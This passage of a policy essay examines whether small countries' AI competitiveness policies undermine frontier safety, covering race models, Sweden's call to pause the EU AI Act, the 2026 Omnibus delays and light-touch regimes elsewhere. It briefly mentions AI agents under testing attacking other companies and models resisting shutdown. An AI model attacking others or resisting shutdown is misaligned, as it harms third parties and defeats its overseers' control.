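Verdonck adds that the large country could pay the small one to cooperate. According to Verdonck, cooperation also becomes more attractive as borders become easier to cross, because competition then leaves both governments with less. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since a research office can move more easily than a factory.

### Duties that follow the sale

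In Kanbur and Keen's model, shops charge the tax of the country they are in. If shoppers instead owed their home country's tax wherever they bought, they would have no tax reason to cross the border. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models work more like this second tax, because they apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer that moved from Dublin to Zurich would have the same obligations unless it also gave up its EU customers.

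Suppose safety duties cost a developer $100 million a year, and moving to a country with laxer rules would cost it the equivalent of $30 million a year. If all the duties depended on the developer's location, it would save a net $70 million a year by moving. If $90 million of the cost depended instead on where it sold its models, moving would avoid only $10 million a year, less than the cost of the move, so it would stay. The small country would have loosened its rules without attracting anybody, and the value of its original four units would fall from 4 to 3.6.

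Countries with strict rules can still attract large AI investments. Microsoft announced that it would invest 34 billion kronor in Sweden in June 2024, about two weeks after EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, welcomed the money as a gain for competitiveness, according to the Government Offices of Sweden's *Prime Minister took part in press conference on AI investment in Sweden* (2024). The Act did not keep Microsoft out, but one investment cannot show how much more Sweden would have received under laxer rules.

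Some duties depend on location, and they may become the most important for frontier safety. In July 2026, AI agents that developers were still testing attacked other companies, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests. A law requiring secure test sites or inspections of large training runs would most naturally apply where the computers are. A country without such a law could then advertise that fact to attract developers.

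Norway could probably impose security rules on the existing data centre site near Narvik without losing its American customers, who would find it expensive to leave once their processors were running there. But companies choosing a location for the next site might then prefer Sweden or Finland, which also have cheap electricity. The argument that competitiveness policy conflicts with safety is strongest when countries compete for new sites, although few governments have written such security rules yet.

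### More competitors and a more dangerous race

Competitiveness policy could also make AI more dangerous by adding a competitor, even if it changes no rules. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal model of this risk. In it, $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, wins. Its AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

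A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures its enmity towards the rival. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. When the parameter $\mu$ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the others' choices.

If nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, every team chooses

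$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or full safety if that number is above 1. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, four teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. A fifth team lowers it to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 60 percent.

However, adding teams can also reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With $\mu = 5$ and the same enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

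The most realistic case for a small country is that all teams know each other's ability, since developers publish test results and can use each other's models. The leader then bases its safety level only on its lead over the second team. If $\Delta$ is that lead in ability and $e$ is enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of $s = \Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader has an ability of 0.9, the second team has 0.6 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If a small country enters with an ability of 0.3, neither changes. If it enters with 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 percent.

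Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION are far too weak to have this effect. A frontier developer of the kind European leaders asked for in December could, but only if it succeeded. The model therefore gives much more reason to worry about a large allied project than about visas or venture funds.

The model also implies, oddly, that a country hosting data centres would make the leading developer more careful by giving it extra computing power, and less careful by giving that power to the developer in second place. The model leaves out too much for a government to choose which developers to host on this basis. It treats the race as a single contest that one team wins outright, with no government to intervene. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team.

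In newer models, developers choose how fast to go. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the period between AI that automates software engineering for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing developers complete this period in 18 months. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts.

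In the main version of Gan's model, each developer races harder when there are more developers. In another version, each may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Gan also finds that restraint by one developer achieves much less than a rule for everyone. A strict law in a small country that hosted one developer would presumably have the same weakness.

In the two-firm model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), however, racing and slowing down can both be stable when the danger is moderate. Each firm's choice then depends partly on what it expects the other to do, so diplomacy that changed those expectations could affect whether they race. Faster progress in safety research makes slowing down more likely but does not rule out a race.

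### Sweden's call to pause the AI Act

Sweden, a borderline small country, is the clearest example of a government asking for weaker AI rules in order to compete. In February 2025 Prime Minister Kristersson warned that Europe could become "some kind of a museum" unless it caught up with American and Chinese growth, and he wanted softer AI rules (Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a ‘museum’ if it doesn’t innovate in AI* (2025)). That June his office confirmed that he would raise the idea of pausing the AI Act's implementation at a summit of EU leaders. He was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025).

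Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reports that Kristersson told the Swedish parliament it was confusing for the Act to take effect without common standards. It is less clear how hard he pressed for a pause at the summit. His EU minister, Jessica Rosencrantz, told a parliamentary committee that he raised the AI rules and the need for standards, but the minutes do not record her mentioning a pause (Riksdagen, *Uppteckningar vid EU-nämndens sammanträden*, 2025).

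The missing standards mainly concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Such standards set out in detail how a company can show that it has complied with the law, and the European bodies that write them were late. Companies can fairly complain about a law, even a good one, if they cannot find out how to comply with it.

The complaint also fits Sweden's plans. Its 2026 AI strategy aims to make the country excellent at applying AI and rejects competing to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products use (Realtid's *AI-strategin pressas av näringslivet*). Rules for high-risk AI impose costs on Swedish companies and hospitals that apply it. Sweden has much less to gain from delaying the duties on frontier developers, because almost all of those developers are foreign.

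However, pausing the whole Act would have delayed both sets of rules, because the duties for general-purpose models were not due to start until August 2025. A Czech deputy minister, Jan Kavalirek, suggested postponing everything not yet in force by two years, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. In July, a group of European founders and investors cited Kristersson when they asked for a pause, but their complaint was that the code of practice for general-purpose models was late (MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025)). An objection about hiring and lending software had become part of a campaign that would also have delayed frontier safety duties.

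### What the 2026 Omnibus delayed

The campaign partly succeeded. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, a change Swedish employers wanted, according to the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025). EU governments gave final approval to the resulting law, the AI Omnibus, on 29 June 2026 (CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*).

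The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) covers labelling of AI-generated content. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* confirms that the dates for general-purpose models did not change.

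| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including frontier models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

For some products, the delay could last much longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that type without extra duties until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus also narrows some of the rules. HaystackID notes that AI that only assists users or improves performance is no longer automatically high-risk when it is part of a product. Still, the Omnibus does not suspend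 the Act, as DLA Piper points out.

The Omnibus is good evidence that arguments about competitiveness can weaken AI rules, which matters to people such as job applicants rejected by a faulty program. But it offers little evidence that these arguments weaken frontier safety, because developers must still test their models and reduce serious risks. AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids is a partial exception, since the delayed rules could help prevent serious accidents.

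Sweden's own effect was probably small. The Commission was already preparing to simplify its digital rules, and other governments and many companies wanted a delay. Sweden also could not have undercut its neighbours, because an EU member cannot exempt companies from the Act. Kristersson asked to relax the rules for all 27 countries. It is too early to say whether the delay has brought any investment to Sweden or the rest of Europe.

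Larger countries provide a better example of competitiveness working against frontier safety. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. The duties survived, but the episode suggests that governments are most tempted to weaken frontier rules when they have a domestic developer to protect, and most small countries have none.

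### Light rules in four small countries

Switzerland, New Zealand, Israel and Singapore are outside the EU and could in principle undercut it. All four have chosen light AI rules and linked that choice to innovation.

In February 2025 the Swiss government decided against a general AI law like the EU's. It planned to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and to change Swiss law mainly sector by sector. Its aims were to strengthen Switzerland as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights and increase public trust. In its AI strategy, published that July, New Zealand promised a light-touch approach based on existing laws such as the Privacy Act. Israel's 2023 policy leaves AI regulation to each sector's regulators and favors voluntary tools over a broad law.

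Singapore also relies mainly on voluntary frameworks, but it makes binding rules when it sees a specific danger at home. In 2024 it banned deepfakes of candidates during elections. Its position on frontier models is harder to reconcile with its foreign policy, because it signed the September call for mandatory testing but does not require such testing itself. Explaining his support, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", The Straits Times reports. A Singaporean law requiring tests of frontier models would show that he was willing to accept some disadvantage to achieve this.

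These governments openly want to attract AI companies, as the conflict argument assumes, but it is much harder to show that light rules attract them. OpenAI and Anthropic opened their Zurich offices in 2024, before the Swiss government had made its decision, and chose the city mainly for the researchers already there. New Zealand has similarly light rules but no cluster of AI laboratories comparable to Zurich's.

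These governments also have other reasons not to write frontier rules. They have few experts, small markets and no frontier developers, and they benefit from EU rules without paying to enforce them. Showing that they sacrificed frontier safety for competitiveness would require a case in which a government planned a frontier rule and dropped it to attract or keep a developer. No clear public case exists in any of the four.

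If tax competition theory applied directly to AI, places with many developers would have the strictest rules. California partly fits this prediction. It hosts most of America's frontier developers and passed a frontier safety law in 2025, but its governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after much of the industry objected.

### Whether safety can be a competitive advantage

People who think the two aims support each other often point to trust. President Emmanuel Macron wrote on the eve of the December meeting that there would be no mass adoption of AI without it (Enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς*). He gave no evidence, but the effect would not need to be large. Suppose 40 of a country's 100 firms use AI and each gains 100 from it. If safety rules lowered that gain to 95, the country would break even once the number of users reached

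$$\frac{40 \times 100}{95} \approx 42.1.$$

The rules would pay for themselves if they persuaded about 3.5 percent of the remaining firms to adopt AI.

Most customers want different kinds of safety from the kind at issue here. A bank wants a model that protects confidential data and makes few mistakes, but it has little reason to ask whether the model would resist being shut down. Hundreds of millions of people began using ChatGPT before any law required frontier developers to test for such behavior. Trust can also increase without safety improving, for example if a government introduces a reassuring label that is easy to earn.

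A serious accident could change what customers ask for, and would probably damage trust everywhere, including in countries with strict rules of their own. A small country that wants its people to adopt AI therefore has a reason to want frontier models tested well, but this is a better argument for joining an international rule than for passing its own.

Safety testing might also become an export industry. Small countries already have successful companies that inspect things customers cannot easily check for themselves. Marine insurers founded Norway's DNV in 1864 to inspect ships, and it now certifies ships and energy equipment around the world. The Swiss company SGS, which tests and inspects goods, has nearly 100,000 employees.

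The market for testing frontier models alone would be small. If eight developers each spent $50 million a year on outside tests and the made-up country's firms won a quarter of the work, they would earn $100 million, or 0.02 percent of GDP. Testing ordinary AI products in banks, hospitals and factories could bring in much more. The same firms might then do both kinds of testing, as long as frontier developers accepted them.

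Exporting AI tests would also change what the government wanted from other countries. Companies buy inspections mainly when a law, an insurer or a customer requires them, so the exporting country would gain from strict rules abroad. But it would also gain if other countries readily accepted its firms' certificates, so it might defend a careless tester to protect its industry, as other governments do with careless developers.

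### Leicht's argument for strength first

Leicht thinks safety advocates should help middle powers become economically strong before trying to affect how developers build AI. He accepts that these countries might one day influence development again, as a third centre of power beside the United States and China, but only if they first pursue their own interests without compromise. He also accepts that his approach may make governments less interested in safety rules in the short term.

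Elsewhere, Leicht recommends that countries specialise in bottlenecks between better AI and economic growth, such as chip-making equipment, industrial data or robotics. Developers may not offer their full range of products to a country with no profitable industry that uses AI, especially if its rules are expensive to follow. In the Riksdagen minutes, Rosencrantz similarly argues that economic strength decides geopolitical influence.

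This argument is partly persuasive. A government that fears losing its AI supply, its largest taxpayers or its military protection will take few risks over a safety test. Some economic strength also helps a country stand firm. In the earlier example of a market-access coalition, a dispute with the developer was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points. If good reserve models halved the harm from losing the developer's model, 2.5 points would be enough.

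General economic growth adds much less leverage. If the made-up country's economy grew by a fifth, an excellent result for a decade of competitiveness policy, the hypothetical developer's profit there would rise from $50 million to $60 million a year. That is still far too little to make it adopt a $500 million safeguard. A large middle power might gain enough leverage through growth, but a small country almost certainly cannot gain it through the size of its market.

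Controlling a bottleneck in the AI supply chain could give a small country more power than its market does. But the best European example, the Netherlands with ASML, is not encouraging for safety, because the country has gained no visible say over how developers test their models.

Developers have listened to some people without this kind of economic strength. For example, findings by British testers and ETH Zurich researchers led them to make modest repairs. Leicht could fairly reply that expertise will not make a developer give up a profitable release. But a small country would need a long time to build enough economic strength to do that, while it can train good testers within a few years.

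### When the two aims conflict

Competitiveness and frontier safety are most likely to conflict when a duty depends on where a developer works, the developer can easily move, and no common minimum stops neighbouring countries from offering lighter rules. Rules for secure training and testing sites could soon meet all three conditions in the Nordic countries. Norway could use its 2027 chairmanship of Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation to propose a shared minimum before the countries start competing to offer lighter rules. This would prevent such competition between Narvik and northern Sweden, but a company could still build in Portugal or Texas.

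The conflict also grows when a government has a promising developer of its own. If the European plans of December 2026 produce a frontier company, the Commission's willingness to enforce the AI Act against it will be better evidence of its commitment to safety than any declaration. A government can reduce the temptation to be lenient by giving enforcement decisions to an agency that does not also promote the company.

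Most other competitiveness policies can coexist with safety. A country can help its hospitals use AI, give researchers visas and finance young firms while supporting strict duties for the few companies that train frontier models. Its own firms may even like such duties. In November 2026, founders at Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki, asked for less of the AI red tape that burdens small companies and for tougher enforcement of competition rules against their largest rivals, the dominant platforms (Tech.eu's *€100B in company value, one shared ambition* (2026)).

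Competitiveness and safety support each other when someone will pay for evidence that an AI system is safe. The buyer might be an insurer, a cautious customer or a developer that must meet EU requirements, and a small country with skilled testers could earn money from all three. But the country would have to let its testers report bad results about companies it hoped to attract.
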